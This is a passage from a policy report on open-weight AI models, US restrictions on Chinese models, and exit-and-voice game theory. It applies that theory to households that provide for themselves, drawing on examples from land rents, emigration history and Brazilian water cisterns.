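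The rule does not restrict the publication of weights. It also abolishes an export control on model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that this control exempted published weights, so it would hardly have mattered to households. The government still has power over closed models without it, as the June order to Anthropic showed.

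Chinese developers expect delays, according to people familiar with their plans cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot, which makes Kimi, usually leaves about six months between major releases, and expects that to become a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. These forecasts were made within about a week of the rule taking effect, and the companies may adapt. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a redesign of an existing 750-billion-parameter model that, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

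GLM-5.5 was already late before the rule, partly because American companies had become better at preventing *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic reported that its defences cut the reasoning others could extract from its models by 90 to 99 percent. A family that cancels its American subscription and downloads a Chinese model may therefore still depend on American companies, since the model may have been trained on their models' answers and with their chips.

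If developers stopped releasing new open models tomorrow, a household would notice little at first. Its model could still explain how to prune an apple tree, and the family could give it newer documents on medicines or tax rules. A village that sells software or bookkeeping to pay for medicine and spare parts would be at greater risk of losing income, because its customers can compare its work with that of competitors who use the latest closed models. The village's model might soon be too weak to earn money, even if it still met the village's own needs.

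### What the law restricts

As of October 2026, the United States had no general ban on Chinese open models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated one and decided against it. The two most specific proposals concern government computers, and neither had become law by mid-October, when CTB with Zhou Zhou summarized them.

The China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, would bar federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on such models, with limited exceptions for purposes such as security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027 would require the Defense Department to ban models from a list of Chinese developers that includes Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, as well as models substantially derived from theirs, so renaming a copy would not avoid the ban. Under either bill, a family could still run Alibaba's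 Qwen at home, but a cooperative that sold Qwen-based software to a federal agency would lose that customer.

Another bill would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A draft Senate bill could matter more for future releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators want to let the government block unsafe models and to give AI companies a legal duty of care. Depending on its wording, the blocking power might stop a developer from publishing weights, but it would come too late for weights people had already downloaded.

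Officials could also target the websites that distribute models. Lawfare describes a debate that has included liability for companies that host Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions are "on the table". If the main American download site removed Qwen, existing users would keep their copies, but new users would have to find a foreign site or get a copy from someone who already had one.

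### Could people shut out of the economy trade with one another?

Even if AI and robots did nearly all paid work and their owners had no use for most people's labour, some economists would argue that the people left out could still trade with one another. A baker, a builder and a nurse could go on exchanging bread, roofs and care as they do today. The argument comes from textbook trade theory, in which a new trading partner adds to people's options and anyone can refuse its offers. Self-provision seems to strengthen it, because a family that can always live from its own plot need never accept a wage that buys less than the plot provides. If the argument holds, automation could raise living standards but not push them below today's level.

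The conclusion follows if the people left out keep the land, energy and materials they use now. Kulveit and colleagues reply that an automated economy could outbid them for these resources. In the more extreme of their two economic scenarios, people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks rich.

For example, a plot might yield a harvest worth 10,000 a year, ignoring the cost of seed and tools. An owner who farms it keeps all 10,000, while a tenant who pays 4,000 in rent keeps 6,000. A data-center or solar developer then offers 15,000 a year for the plot.

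| Yearly rent the plot can fetch | Owner's best income | Tenant's income from farming |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10,000, by farming | 6,000 |
| 8,000 | 10,000, by farming | 2,000 |
| 15,000 | 15,000, by leasing the plot out | −5,000, so the tenant leaves |

The owner gains 5,000 a year, but only by becoming a landlord who buys food from others. The tenant has lost a livelihood, even though the soil and the family's AI model are as good as before and the neighbours still want to buy vegetables. The tenant's minimum living standard was the harvest minus the rent, which fell to nothing when the rent reached 10,000.

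The plot now produces more in total, as economists say. If the tenant received 6,000 of the developer's 15,000, the owner would still have 9,000, more than twice the old rent. But nothing in the market obliges the owner to share, so the tenant would need a tax, a law or an unusually generous owner to get a share.

Higher food prices would not save the tenant either. The family would need a harvest worth 21,000 to pay 15,000 and keep 6,000, so crop prices would have to more than double. A family that eats all of its harvest has nothing to sell, so it gains nothing from higher prices, and neighbours who buy their food would be worse off.

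Property tax can threaten even farmers who own their land. If land sells for twenty times its yearly rent, a plot that could rent for 15,000 a year is worth 300,000, and a 1 percent property tax takes 3,000 of a harvest worth 10,000. If the plot could rent for 50,000, it is worth a million and the tax takes the entire harvest. The owner would be wealthy but unable to keep farming without another income. Many American states avoid this by taxing farmland on its value as a farm.

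The gap between the two bids can be much wider than in the example. At the yield and price used for the family's budget, a hectare of wheat brings in $750 a year. The same hectare can hold about half a megawatt of solar panels, which generate about 880 megawatt-hours a year if they average a fifth of their peak output. At an assumed $40 per megawatt-hour, that electricity is worth about $35,000. A developer who paid 5 percent of that revenue in rent would pay $1,750, more than twice the value of the whole wheat crop.

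However, developers need far less land than farmers. The world has about 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, and solar panels on 1 percent of it would generate around 40 percent as much electricity as the world now uses. Developers could also build on deserts and poor pasture. For some years, therefore, tenants near power lines, substations and water will be most at risk, while developers may not bid at all for land in a remote valley. Land prices would rise generally only if the automated economy grew far beyond anything under construction. But other resources can become scarce sooner, as computer memory did in 2026.

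Kulveit and colleagues describe a second way the floor could fail, in which the economy becomes so devoted to serving AI that it stops maintaining the supply chains people rely on. If too few customers have money for well-pump seals, the factory that makes them closes, and even a family that owns its land outright has to carry water when its pump fails. According to the textbook argument, people would keep today's living standards, but those depend on today's mines, factories and chip plants. Two billion people who kept those facilities might manage without the robots' owners, but the valley of two thousand could not support a chip plant, however fairly its members traded with one another.

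None of this makes poverty inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder scenario in which people lose influence over the economy but remain well off, through public payments or through owning AI capital, which might also give them some bargaining power. For people with neither, the minimum standard of living depends on secure access to land, energy and materials. A community can own its land jointly and refuse to lease it to developers, though it gives up the higher rent. A tenant with a thirty-year lease at 4,000 could stay on the plot whatever the developer offered, as long as a court would enforce the lease against the landlord.

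## When the option to leave makes a government give way

A lease protects a tenant only while the government lets the courts enforce it. Eighteenth-century writers argued that a ruler might respect property even when nobody could force the ruler to, because some subjects could take their wealth and leave.

### Wealth that could move

Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, traces this theory to the growth of commerce and finance. New instruments such as the bill of exchange, a written order that let a merchant in one city draw money in another, made it possible to move wealth across borders, which owners of land and buildings could not do. Montesquieu thought this had forced rulers to govern more wisely than they intended, because sudden arbitrary acts no longer brought in money. The Scottish economist James Steuart likewise thought that private wealth escaped a statesman whenever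 he tried to seize it.

Adam Smith gave two reasons why governments find capital harder to tax than land. Anyone can see how much land a person owns, while the size of a merchant's capital is almost always a secret. Land also cannot move, whereas the owner of capital "is properly a citizen of the world" and will leave a country that taxes or questions its merchants too harshly. The work the capital paid for then stops, and the sovereign loses revenue along with everyone else.

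Hirschman was less enthusiastic about this restraint. By the 1970s, he argued, the rich often moved their money abroad when a government planned to tax their privileges or share the gains of growth more fairly, and the threat alone could make such reforms costly or even block them. The power to leave therefore restrains good governments as well as bad ones. He expected the threat to be weaker in the largest countries, where owners of capital have nowhere better to go and try to influence public opinion instead.

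Montesquieu's argument depends on wealth that is easy to move or hide, but a household that provides for itself mostly owns things that are harder to move and hide, such as land, solar panels and batteries. Only its model weights resemble a bill of exchange. The crown also badly wanted the merchant's money and suffered when it left, while a modern government might hardly notice that a household had gone. The merchant could leave and his ruler needed him, and it takes a more exact model to see what happens when a person has only one of these advantages.

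### A game between a citizen and a government

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's ideas into a game between a government and a citizen. The game begins just after the government has taken something from the citizen, such as money, property or a civil right. The loss counts as 1, and every other quantity is measured on the same scale.

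The citizen can leave, put up with the loss, or protest. Leaving gives the citizen the exit payoff *E*, and putting up with the loss gives 0. Clark and colleagues call the second choice loyalty, though it involves no affection for the government. Protesting reduces the citizen's payoff by *c*, which represents time, money or danger. After a protest, the government either gives the benefit back or ignores the citizen, who must then choose again between leaving and staying. Whenever the citizen stays, the government gains the loyalty value *L*, which might be votes, future taxes or continued investment.

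| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen leaves at once | *E* | 1 |
| Citizen accepts the loss | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| Citizen protests, government gives the benefit back | 1 − *c* | *L* |
| Citizen protests, government ignores it, citizen leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| Citizen protests, government ignores it, citizen stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. A citizen whose protest has failed has lost *c* either way, so the citizen leaves if *E* is above zero. The government can foresee this. If *E* is zero or less, it ignores the protest, because the citizen will stay anyway and ignoring brings it 1 + *L*, while giving in brings only *L*. If *E* is above zero, ignoring the protest brings the government 1 and giving in brings it *L*, so it gives in only when *L* is above 1. The citizen can foresee this too, and protests only if the government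 will give in and the result, 1 − *c*, is at least as good as leaving.

| | Autonomous government (*L* ≤ 1) | Dependent government (*L* > 1) |
|---|---|---|
| *E* ≤ 0 | Citizen accepts the loss | Citizen accepts the loss |
| *E* > 0, and protest could pay (*E* ≤ 1 − *c*) | Citizen leaves | Citizen protests and gets the benefit back |
| *E* > 0, and leaving is better than even a successful protest (*E* > 1 − *c*) | Citizen leaves | Citizen leaves, although the government would have given in |

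The bottom right-hand cell describes wealthy parents who could force a public school to improve but send their children to a private one instead. Clark and colleagues call this tragic.

In this first version the government has already taken the benefit, but a government that expects to hand it back would have little reason to take it. Clark and colleagues therefore add an earlier move, in which the government decides whether to take the benefit. If it doesn't, the citizen keeps 1 and the government gets *L*. They also assume that protest lowers the government's payoff, and that *E* is below 1, since otherwise the citizen would leave whatever the government did.

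A dependent government now has no reason to take the benefit when the citizen could leave. If it did, it would either give in after a costly protest or lose the citizen and get 1, and both outcomes are worse than *L*. In every other case it takes the benefit. A credible exit threat is therefore necessary for influence but not sufficient, because the government must also depend on the person who might leave.

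The people with the most influence in this version never protest, because the government leaves them alone. Clark and colleagues give the example of the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family that reportedly controlled 40 percent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto is "To be, not to be seen". Helpless people do not protest either, so a quiet population may be very powerful or powerless.

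### Three cases

Let the cost of protest be 0.2 throughout, and let the citizen be a family that has considered living off its own land.

Suppose first that the land is poor and *E* is −0.3, so leaving would be worse for the family than accepting the loss. Taking the benefit gives a government that values the family's loyalty at 2 a payoff of 3 instead of 2, and one that values it at only 0.4 a payoff of 1.4 instead of 0.4. Both governments therefore take the benefit, and the family stays with 0. Protesting would only reduce that to −0.2.

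With better land, cheap panels and a good open model, *E* rises to 0.5. If *L* is 2, the family would respond to any loss by protesting, because a successful protest is worth 0.8 and leaving only 0.5. The government would then give in, because 2 is more than the 1 it would have after the family left. Knowing this, the government takes nothing, and the family keeps 1 without protesting or leaving.

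If *E* stays at 0.5 but *L* falls to 0.4, the government gets 1 by taking the benefit and 0.4 by not taking it, so it takes the benefit and the family leaves with 0.5. The family's preparations have protected it from half of the loss, but they have given it no leverage, because the government has done what it would have done to a family with no land. Improving the land until *E* reached 0.9 would cut the loss to a tenth, but the government would still take the benefit.

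### What determines the exit payoff

The game treats *E* as given, but for a real household it depends on how much the government takes. If the government takes an amount *T*, and providing for oneself costs *K* more than staying, then leaving saves *T* and costs *K*. Measured against the amount taken, the exit payoff is

*E* = (*T* − *K*)/*T* = 1 − *K*/*T*

At the 2020 prices in Kleinebrahm's study, the extra cost of supplying a 120-square-metre house with energy off the grid, *K*, was about €6,900 a year. If the government put a levy of €1,000 a year on grid customers, *E* would be −5.9, and nobody would take a threat to disconnect seriously. The levy would have to exceed €6,900 for leaving to save money. At the costs expected for 2050, a levy of more than €2,600 would be enough if the cost of staying on the grid did not change.

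Cheaper technology thus lowers the amount a government can take before people have a reason to leave, but it does not make the government give up the whole levy. In the game of Clark and colleagues, the government takes everything or nothing, whereas a real government can choose an amount in between, such as €2,500. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006), leaders can choose any division between themselves and their citizens. If the citizens have not organized, the leaders offer them exactly what they could get by leaving. A dependent government that acted this way would respond to cheap solar panels by keeping the levy just low enough to stop people disconnecting, so the panels would give people only modest leverage.

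A government's patience also matters, because most of the value of a loyal citizen lies in the future. Clark and colleagues show this with a government that has raised a tax on wealth which its owner can move within a year. Suppose the rate was 20 percent and is now 50. The government can keep the higher rate, collect 50 this year and nothing afterwards, or go back to collecting 20 every year. Let δ be the weight it gives to next year's revenue compared with this year's. It goes back to the lower rate if

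δ ≥ 1 − (lower rate)/(higher rate)

which here is 0.6. A ruler who expects to fall before next year's taxes come in will keep the higher rate and let the wealth go.

According to the same paper, Mexican governments between 1876 and 1929 respected the interests of industries that used sophisticated technology, because they needed the people in those industries and those people had other options. The same governments remained predatory toward the general population. People who are able to leave gain influence from it, but their neighbours may not.

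But some people with nowhere to go can bluff. Suppose a government with an *L* of 2 does not know whether a protesting family could really live off its land. If it gives in, it gets 2. If it ignores the protest, it gets 1 if the family leaves and 3 if the family stays. It does better by giving in if it thinks the family is at least 50% likely to leave. In general, the chance must be at least 1/*L*, so bluffing works best against the most dependent governments and never works against one whose *L* is below 1. Clark and colleagues advise citizens without a credible exit threat to avoid revealing that they lack one, which for a homesteader would mean not posting every failed harvest online.

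### What automation does to dependence

Open models, panels and machines can raise *E*, but automation may also lower *L*, because a government that needs fewer taxpayers and soldiers loses less when a citizen leaves. Clark and colleagues analyze oil in the same way, and expect its effect to depend more on the share of government revenue it provides than on the amount. By the same reasoning, the size of an AI industry would matter less than the share of government revenue that came from it.

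A rough calculation shows how the two changes interact. A government imposes a new tax of €1,000 a year on each of a million households. Every household that leaves stops paying the new tax and also €5,000 a year in other taxes. The new tax raises €1 billion a year if nobody leaves, but the government loses money overall once about 167,000 households, or one in six, have left. If automation has cut the other taxes from each household to €500 a year, the government loses money only once about 667,000 households, or two in three, have left. Open models might lead one in six households to leave, but it seems much less likely that they would lead two in three to do so.

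Self-provision also lowers *L* directly. A family that grows its own food and repairs its own machines needs less income and buys less, so it pays less income tax and sales tax. The government then has less left to lose if the family leaves. Self-provision is therefore most useful as a threat when a family could do it but hasn't started.

Governments still depend heavily on working people for revenue. According to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), social security contributions made up 25.5 percent of the average member country's tax revenue in 2023, personal income tax 23.7 percent, and taxes on company profits 11.9 percent. Some of the personal income tax falls on investments. In a separate announcement, the OECD (2025) credited labour taxes with pushing tax revenue to a record high in 2024. These figures predate the AI systems of 2026, so they are a baseline for any later decline.

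*L* may rise for a while before it falls. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which the government taxes labour more heavily than capital, as most governments do. When labour's share of the economy falls, the budget worsens by the size of the fall multiplied by the difference between the two tax rates. If labour were taxed at 35 percent and capital at 20 percent, a fall of ten percentage points in labour's share would cost the government 1.5 percent of the economy's output. Automation could therefore first leave the government short of money, and a government short of money may value its remaining taxpayers more, which would raise *L*.

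A tax on machines would end the shortage and reduce the government's need for workers. *Position* recommends passing such a tax soon, before governments lose all incentive to do so. Its argument about timing is sound, but the law should also specify who receives the money, and citizens must be able to enforce it.

A low average *L* can also hide large differences between groups, because a government may depend on some people and not others. A government that no longer needs most accountants may still need the technicians who keep its power lines and data centers running. If those technicians could live for a year on their own food and electricity, the government would have to take seriously their threats to stop work. The same stores would protect a retired couple but put no pressure on the government.

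People who have leverage now may be able to keep some of its benefits after *L* falls. Clark and colleagues see representative institutions as one way for a dependent ruler to make a believable promise. Investors know that the ruler may need them less in ten years, so they ask for a parliament that can hold the ruler to the bargain. Clark and colleagues think this also explains why oil does more to keep democracy from emerging than to destroy democracies that predate it. If AI revenue works the same way, the rights citizens secure before it arrives will matter a good deal.

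### If the government can seize what the leaver has built

The published game ends when the citizen leaves. That assumption is reasonable for an emigrant with money in a foreign bank, but the government can still reach a family that withdraws to its own land, along with the family's panels and tractor.

This report adds a move to the game of Clark and colleagues. After the family has left, the government decides whether to seize what it has built. *Y* is everything the government would gain from seizure, including the land and equipment. *S* is everything it would lose, including through policing, lawsuits, damage and the neighbours' anger. The government seizes the property if *Y* is greater than *S*. Suppose seizure would lower the family's exit payoff by 0.7, from 0.5 to −0.2.

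| | Seizure costs more than it yields | Seizure yields more than it costs |
|---|---|---|
| *L* = 2 | Government takes nothing, family keeps 1 | Government takes the benefit, family stays with 0 |
| *L* = 0.4 | Government takes the benefit, family leaves with 0.5 | Government takes the benefit, family stays with 0 |

Exit protects the family only if seizing the farm would leave the government worse off. When the government would gain from seizure, the family expects leaving to end badly, so it stays and accepts the original loss. The dependent government gains most from this, since its payoff rises from 2 to 3. Neither government seizes anything, so a visitor who saw a loyal family on an untouched farm might conclude that the government respected property.

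The size of *Y* depends on what the government wants. An autonomous government doesn't need the family's loyalty, so it will seize the farm only if it wants the land, water or electricity. A dependent government also has to consider everyone else who might leave. Seizing one farm could cost more than the farm is worth and still benefit the government if it frightened a thousand other families into staying. Dependent governments thus have the strongest reason both to make concessions to people who might leave and to punish them, and rulers have often chosen punishment. A family reduces the yield when it can hide, carry off or copy what it owns, and an open model helps because the family can keep a copy elsewhere.

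Gehlbach's model contains a milder version of the same idea. Leaders can spend money to make leaving less attractive, as East Germany did with the Berlin Wall, or to make organizing harder. Making organizing harder always helps the leaders. Blocking the way out lets them offer people less, but it also makes people more likely to organize.

### People with no way out

People with no savings, land or second passport have won the vote, shorter working days and cheaper bread. This is the main objection to the game, from which Clark and colleagues conclude that voice is ineffective unless a citizen can leave and the government would mind losing them.

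Some of this disagreement is about what "exit" means. Clark and colleagues define it as any withdrawal of loyalty, including voting against the government, whereas this report has so far treated voting as voice. In their sense, a factory worker who cannot grow food but can vote for the opposition has a credible exit threat. Their game therefore does not imply that people must be able to feed themselves before a government will listen to them.

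The rest of the disagreement is about how citizens come to act together. The game assumes they have already managed to, because it treats a group of citizens as one player. But having no way out can bring them together. If a city doubles the price of electricity when nobody can generate their own, everyone on the street is worse off and nobody can solve the problem alone, so each person has good reason to expect the others at a protest meeting. The more people come, the better the chance of success and the smaller the risk to each, which brings still more people. Neighbours who cannot easily move away have also had years to get to know one another.

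The basic game also assumes that the government knows what its policy does to people. The council might not have known that the new price would leave pensioners in the cold. It would learn this from a few angry meetings, and would also learn that the residents can organize. If it shares some of their interests, or has an election coming, it may back down long before anyone threatens to leave.

Gehlbach's model, in which citizens decide whether to organize, supports part of this objection. Citizens and leaders share a total of 1 if the citizens stay. Suppose that leaving would give the citizens 0.3 and the leaders 0.1. Staying then creates an extra 0.6 to divide. Organized citizens bargain for half of that extra and receive 0.6 in total, while unorganized citizens receive only their exit payoff of 0.3. If organizing reduces their payoff by 0.2, citizens still do better by organizing, because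 they end up with 0.4 instead of 0.3.

If open models and cheap panels raise the citizens' exit payoff to 0.55, organized citizens would receive 0.725 and unorganized ones 0.55. The difference is less than the cost of organizing, so they stop organizing. Their net payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.55, but the leaders' concession falls from 0.6 to 0.55. All citizens in the model are alike, but in a real city, a tenant with no roof for panels would lose from the smaller concession.

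Automation also discourages organizing. If the citizens' exit payoff stays at 0.3 but the leaders would keep 0.5 after a departure, the citizens would get only 0.4 by bargaining. That is 0.1 more than they would receive anyway, which is less than the 0.2 they would give up by organizing. Gehlbach gives the example of Russian workers in the 1990s, who often waited quietly for months of unpaid wages. The debts were concentrated among employers that dominated their local job markets and had little to fear if workers left.

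Together, these two ways of influencing a government suggest that people may have the least influence when leaving is possible but difficult. A dependent government fears departures when leaving is easy, and people organize when leaving is impossible. In between, leaving is too difficult to be a believable threat, but enough people can partly escape the problem that fewer protest, and many will neither leave nor speak up. Leonard Schoppa, whom Gehlbach cites, argued from policy changes in Japan that reform follows a U-shaped curve of this kind.

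People may turn to protest when they have no good alternative. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines one such case, the #Keep4o campaign, in which ChatGPT users tried to reverse OpenAI's decision to retire a model. Many relied on ChatGPT for work or study, and some regarded the model as a companion that could not exist on another company's service. Moving elsewhere seemed pointless, so they campaigned together. OpenAI still had to consider that these customers might cancel, whereas a government that no longer needs its taxpayers would not have to worry about them leaving.

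In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a similar objection to forecasts about AI, criticizing Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides into powerlessness without much of a fight. Textile workers smashed machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Workers who lose their jobs to AI are often highly skilled and may organize better than the machine-breakers did. Jedlička grants that the direct effect of the earlier revolts was often short-lived.

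An organized group can strike or vote, but strikes work only while somebody needs the strikers, and elections only while the government respects the results. If neither works, people can threaten revolt. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) includes a model in which the elite shares just enough wealth to make revolution not worth the trouble, so the threat works without a revolution. It cites evidence that, between 1820 and 1938, European countries extended the right to vote when the danger of revolution was high. Because promises made at such a moment are worth little once the danger has passed, people who have leverage only briefly do well to demand the vote or constitutional rights instead of a single payment.

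Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, doubt that this threat will survive advanced AI. They describe a possible future, and Jedlička is right that people will react as it approaches. But the collective-action objection is strongest where governments still need votes, information or human police officers. If automation removes those needs, being trapped could make people organize without making the government listen.

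### Halfway out

Most households that adopt these technologies will provide for only part of their needs, and the figures for electricity suggest that this could put them in the weak middle position. The German house in Kleinebrahm's study was cheapest to run with solar panels and a heat pump that cut its grid purchases by 73 percent. Suppose a price rise costs an ordinary electrically heated house €1,000 a year, but the house with panels and a heat pump only €270. If joining a campaign against the increase takes time and effort worth €300, only the first household has a good reason to take part. The second household can't credibly threaten to disconnect either, because that would cost it thousands of euros a year.

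The household with panels is still better off than its neighbour, because it has protection and has lost only influence that it no longer needs much. The neighbour has lost an ally, and if the households with panels also have the most money, free time and friends on the council, the campaign may never start.

Halfway exits can also harm the people who have them. *Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar 2006) models a federation whose member governments gain from cooperating but are each tempted to cheat. They deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating for a time, which hurts everyone. A member that would do tolerably well outside the federation may leave rather than endure the punishment. To prevent this, the others have to make the punishment milder, which leads to more cheating.

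A village with a shared battery might face the same problem. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to each household in normal times, because fear of a long dispute keeps people from taking more than their share, but would be worth only 3 once such a dispute began. If each household could get 5 on its own, all of them would leave at the start of a dispute. To keep them, the village softens its penalties until staying through a dispute is worth 5. People then take more than their share more often, and the value of membership in normal times falls to perhaps 8. Every household is 2 worse off because it could leave, even though none has. In Bednar's model, a very poor exit option does no harm because nobody would use it, and an option better than the federation at its best is a gain, but the options in between make their owners worse off.

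Partial self-provision does not always weaken voice. A family with a year's grain in the barn can refuse to work, or lose a job for protesting, without going hungry. This lowers *c* in the game and may keep a campaign going long enough for others to join. The effect depends largely on whether people build up stores separately, each planning to get through the trouble alone, or agree beforehand to use them together.

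A household's leverage also depends on whom it is dealing with. A family that runs Qwen at home can cancel its chatbot subscription immediately, and the company has some reason to care because it needs paying customers. The same family could disconnect from the electricity grid only by paying several times as much for power. It cannot opt out of the criminal law, the army or the tax office while it stays in the country, and to change those it still needs its vote and the support of its neighbours.

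## What withdrawal does to political voice

A household with its own solar panels has less reason to join a campaign against higher electricity prices. Hirschman, who used a railway as one of his main examples, thought such private exits could weaken protest so much that a bad service stayed bad.

### Railways and schools

In Nigeria in the 1960s, the state railway was losing freight to trucks, including peanuts that travelled some 800 miles from the north to the ports, a distance over which trains should have had the advantage. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman argued that this competition helped the railway's managers carry on as before, though economists would expect it to push them to improve service. The treasury covered the railway's losses, so losing customers put little pressure on the managers. They would have found it harder to ignore angry shippers who had no other way to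 reach the coast, but the shippers whom the delays hurt most had already switched to trucks and stopped complaining.

Hirschman saw the same pattern in American public schools. When a school declines, the parents who care most about teaching are the first to pay for a private one, and they are also the most likely to have fought for improvements. Suppose 40 of a school's 400 families regularly attend meetings, and the school board gives way whenever at least 30 families turn up. A private school opens and takes 20 families. If all 20 come from the active 40, the public school loses only 5 percent of its families, but only 20 now attend meetings and the board can ignore them. If the 20 had come from the other 360, 40 families would still attend and the board would still give way.

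The board might even be relieved. Hirschman pointed out that a monopoly whose managers want a quiet life can benefit from a little competition, because it draws away the most troublesome customers. The people left behind are often those who cannot afford to leave. He blamed unequal access to exit, made worse by racial discrimination, for the partial ruin of big American cities.

The economist Milton Friedman wanted to give all parents vouchers they could spend at any school, so that every parent would be free to leave. He thought leaving was a more direct way for parents to express their views than "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman replied that the direct way to express a view is to express it. Vouchers would at least let poorer parents leave too, but Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, doubts that they would force schools to improve. Most families will not send a small child far,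 so they can choose among only a few schools. This leaves them in the weak middle position, where exit is possible but not easy.

An open model could affect a public service in the same way. Suppose a county employs an adviser who tells farmers which pesticides are safe, and some farmers start using a model at home instead. They are probably the ones who would have noticed that the adviser's tables were ten years old. The adviser's office loses its best critics without losing any of its budget, and the farmers who still rely on it go on using the old tables.

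Leaving can also become a habit that stops people from developing other ways to settle disputes. Hirschman reports that among the Kayapó of central Brazil, whoever loses a formal duel must leave the village, and sometimes half the village fights the other half. The people who remain probably feel only relief, but Hirschman thought that people who routinely settle quarrels this way have little occasion to learn how to argue and compromise.

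### What emigration did to protest

In 1778 the French economist and former minister Turgot predicted that the chance to escape to America would force European governments to become just and enlightened. Tens of millions of Europeans emigrated there over the next century and a half. According to Hirschman, their governments, which had once prohibited emigration, were mostly content to see them go. Many of the emigrants might have become revolutionaries at home, and newcomers to America tended to keep quiet at first, so there was less protest on both sides of the Atlantic. Hirschman cites a study of Italy in the ten years before the First World War, which found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher.

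The Italian study shows only that emigration was higher where socialism was weaker. Farm labourers with a strong union may have had less reason to leave, in which case socialism kept people at home and emigration had little effect on it.

Karadja and Prawitz's *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (2019), a study of Sweden, uses the weather to avoid this problem. Severe frosts in the 1860s ruined harvests and started an early wave of emigration to the United States, especially from places with an easy journey to a port. Later emigrants tended to follow earlier ones, so a few bad harvests could raise emigration from a district for decades. Local politics did not cause the frosts, so Karadja and Prawitz could use them to separate the effects of emigration from those of local discontent. They found that emigration strengthened voice. Places that lost more people because of the frosts later had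 more labour movement members, more strikers and more voters, and their local governments spent more on welfare.

The likely reason is that departures improved the position of the workers who stayed. An employer with fewer labourers to choose from had more to lose from a strike, and a labourer with a cousin in Minnesota could credibly threaten to leave. In the game between a citizen and a government, emigration raised the exit payoff and the loyalty value of the people who remained.

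Hirschman suggested another way they might have gained. Many of the countries that people were leaving also extended the vote before 1914, perhaps because governments felt safer doing so once some of the discontented had gone. He found no historian who had examined the idea, and it fits poorly with the evidence that European countries extended the vote when revolution seemed near. Even if he was right, people won the vote because their governments feared them less, which means they had less leverage.

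### Ireland and East Germany

After the Second World War, two European governments came to see emigration as a threat. Between 1956 and 1961, about 15 of every thousand people in Ireland left each year, the highest rate in a century. The Irish had long called emigration a safety valve, but by the late 1950s they were comparing their country to a haemophiliac. Emigration became an issue in a parliamentary election for the first time, the parties drew up economic plans, and in 1958 the country adopted one without opposition. The plan attracted foreign capital and new industry. Emigration fell considerably in the 1960s, though Hirschman leaves open whether the plan or Britain's weakening economy caused the decline.

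East Germany was losing people to West Germany during the same years, and in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall. Both governments needed the people who were leaving, so that need cannot explain why only Ireland responded with reform. Elections probably explain much of the difference. Irish politicians could lose office if voters blamed them for rural emigration. East Germany's leaders could not be voted out, and a wall threatened their power less than reform did.

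The government also deported some of its critics to West Germany, where they could no longer organize people in East Germany. Hirschman describes deportation as something authoritarian regimes do in their more humane moments. For decades, East Germany fitted his original account because people who might have led an opposition were in another country.

In 1989 exit and voice began to reinforce each other. After Hungary opened its border with Austria, tens of thousands of East Germans left across it within weeks. From 25 September, crowds demonstrated in Leipzig on thirteen Mondays in a row, with more than 300,000 people on 6 November. The Wall fell three days later. Hirschman's later paper, *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, credits emigration and mass protest together with bringing down the regime, although people had earlier experienced them mainly as alternatives.

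Pfaff, in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the mass departures gave protesters a focal point. People who had kept their discontent to themselves could see how many others shared it, and could expect a crowd if they went into the street. A 2003 article by Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared East German counties and found that protest increased with emigration up to a point, but weakened where very many people had left. The remaining residents could see from each departure that others were unhappy too, but they also lost a friend or colleague who might have marched with them.

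Households that leave a power company or a public service one at a time send a much weaker signal than a crowd at a border. If a tenth of a city disconnects from the grid over ten years, nobody sees them leave together. Neighbours may notice the solar panels on a roof, but they cannot tell whether the owner is angry with the utility or just wants to save money.

### Water cisterns in northeast Brazil

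Unlike emigrants, a family that installs a water tank still lives among the same neighbours and votes in the same town. *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of how such tanks affect people's politics. The trial is the strongest evidence that self-provision can free people's political choices.

The trial took place among poor rural households in Brazil's dry northeast, where politicians often trade favours for votes, a practice known as *clientelism*. In 2012, an election year during the region's worst drought in fifty years, 21 percent of the people surveyed asked a candidate for some private benefit. Politicians granted about half of these requests. A third of the requests were for health care and a quarter for water. Voting is secret, so many people try to prove their loyalty by wearing a candidate's sticker or hanging a flag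 on their house.

The researchers worked with a Brazilian charity to offer some of these households a free cistern, a partly buried concrete tank that collects rain from the roof, holds 16,000 litres and costs about $1,000. Spread over a year, a full tank gives a family of four about 11 litres per person per day, which covers drinking and cooking. The sample consisted of 1,308 households with neither piped drinking water nor a cistern, in 425 small neighbourhoods across 40 municipalities. A random draw assigned cisterns to 615 households in 189 neighbourhoods, and local politicians had no say in who got one. The other 693 households received nothing from the project.

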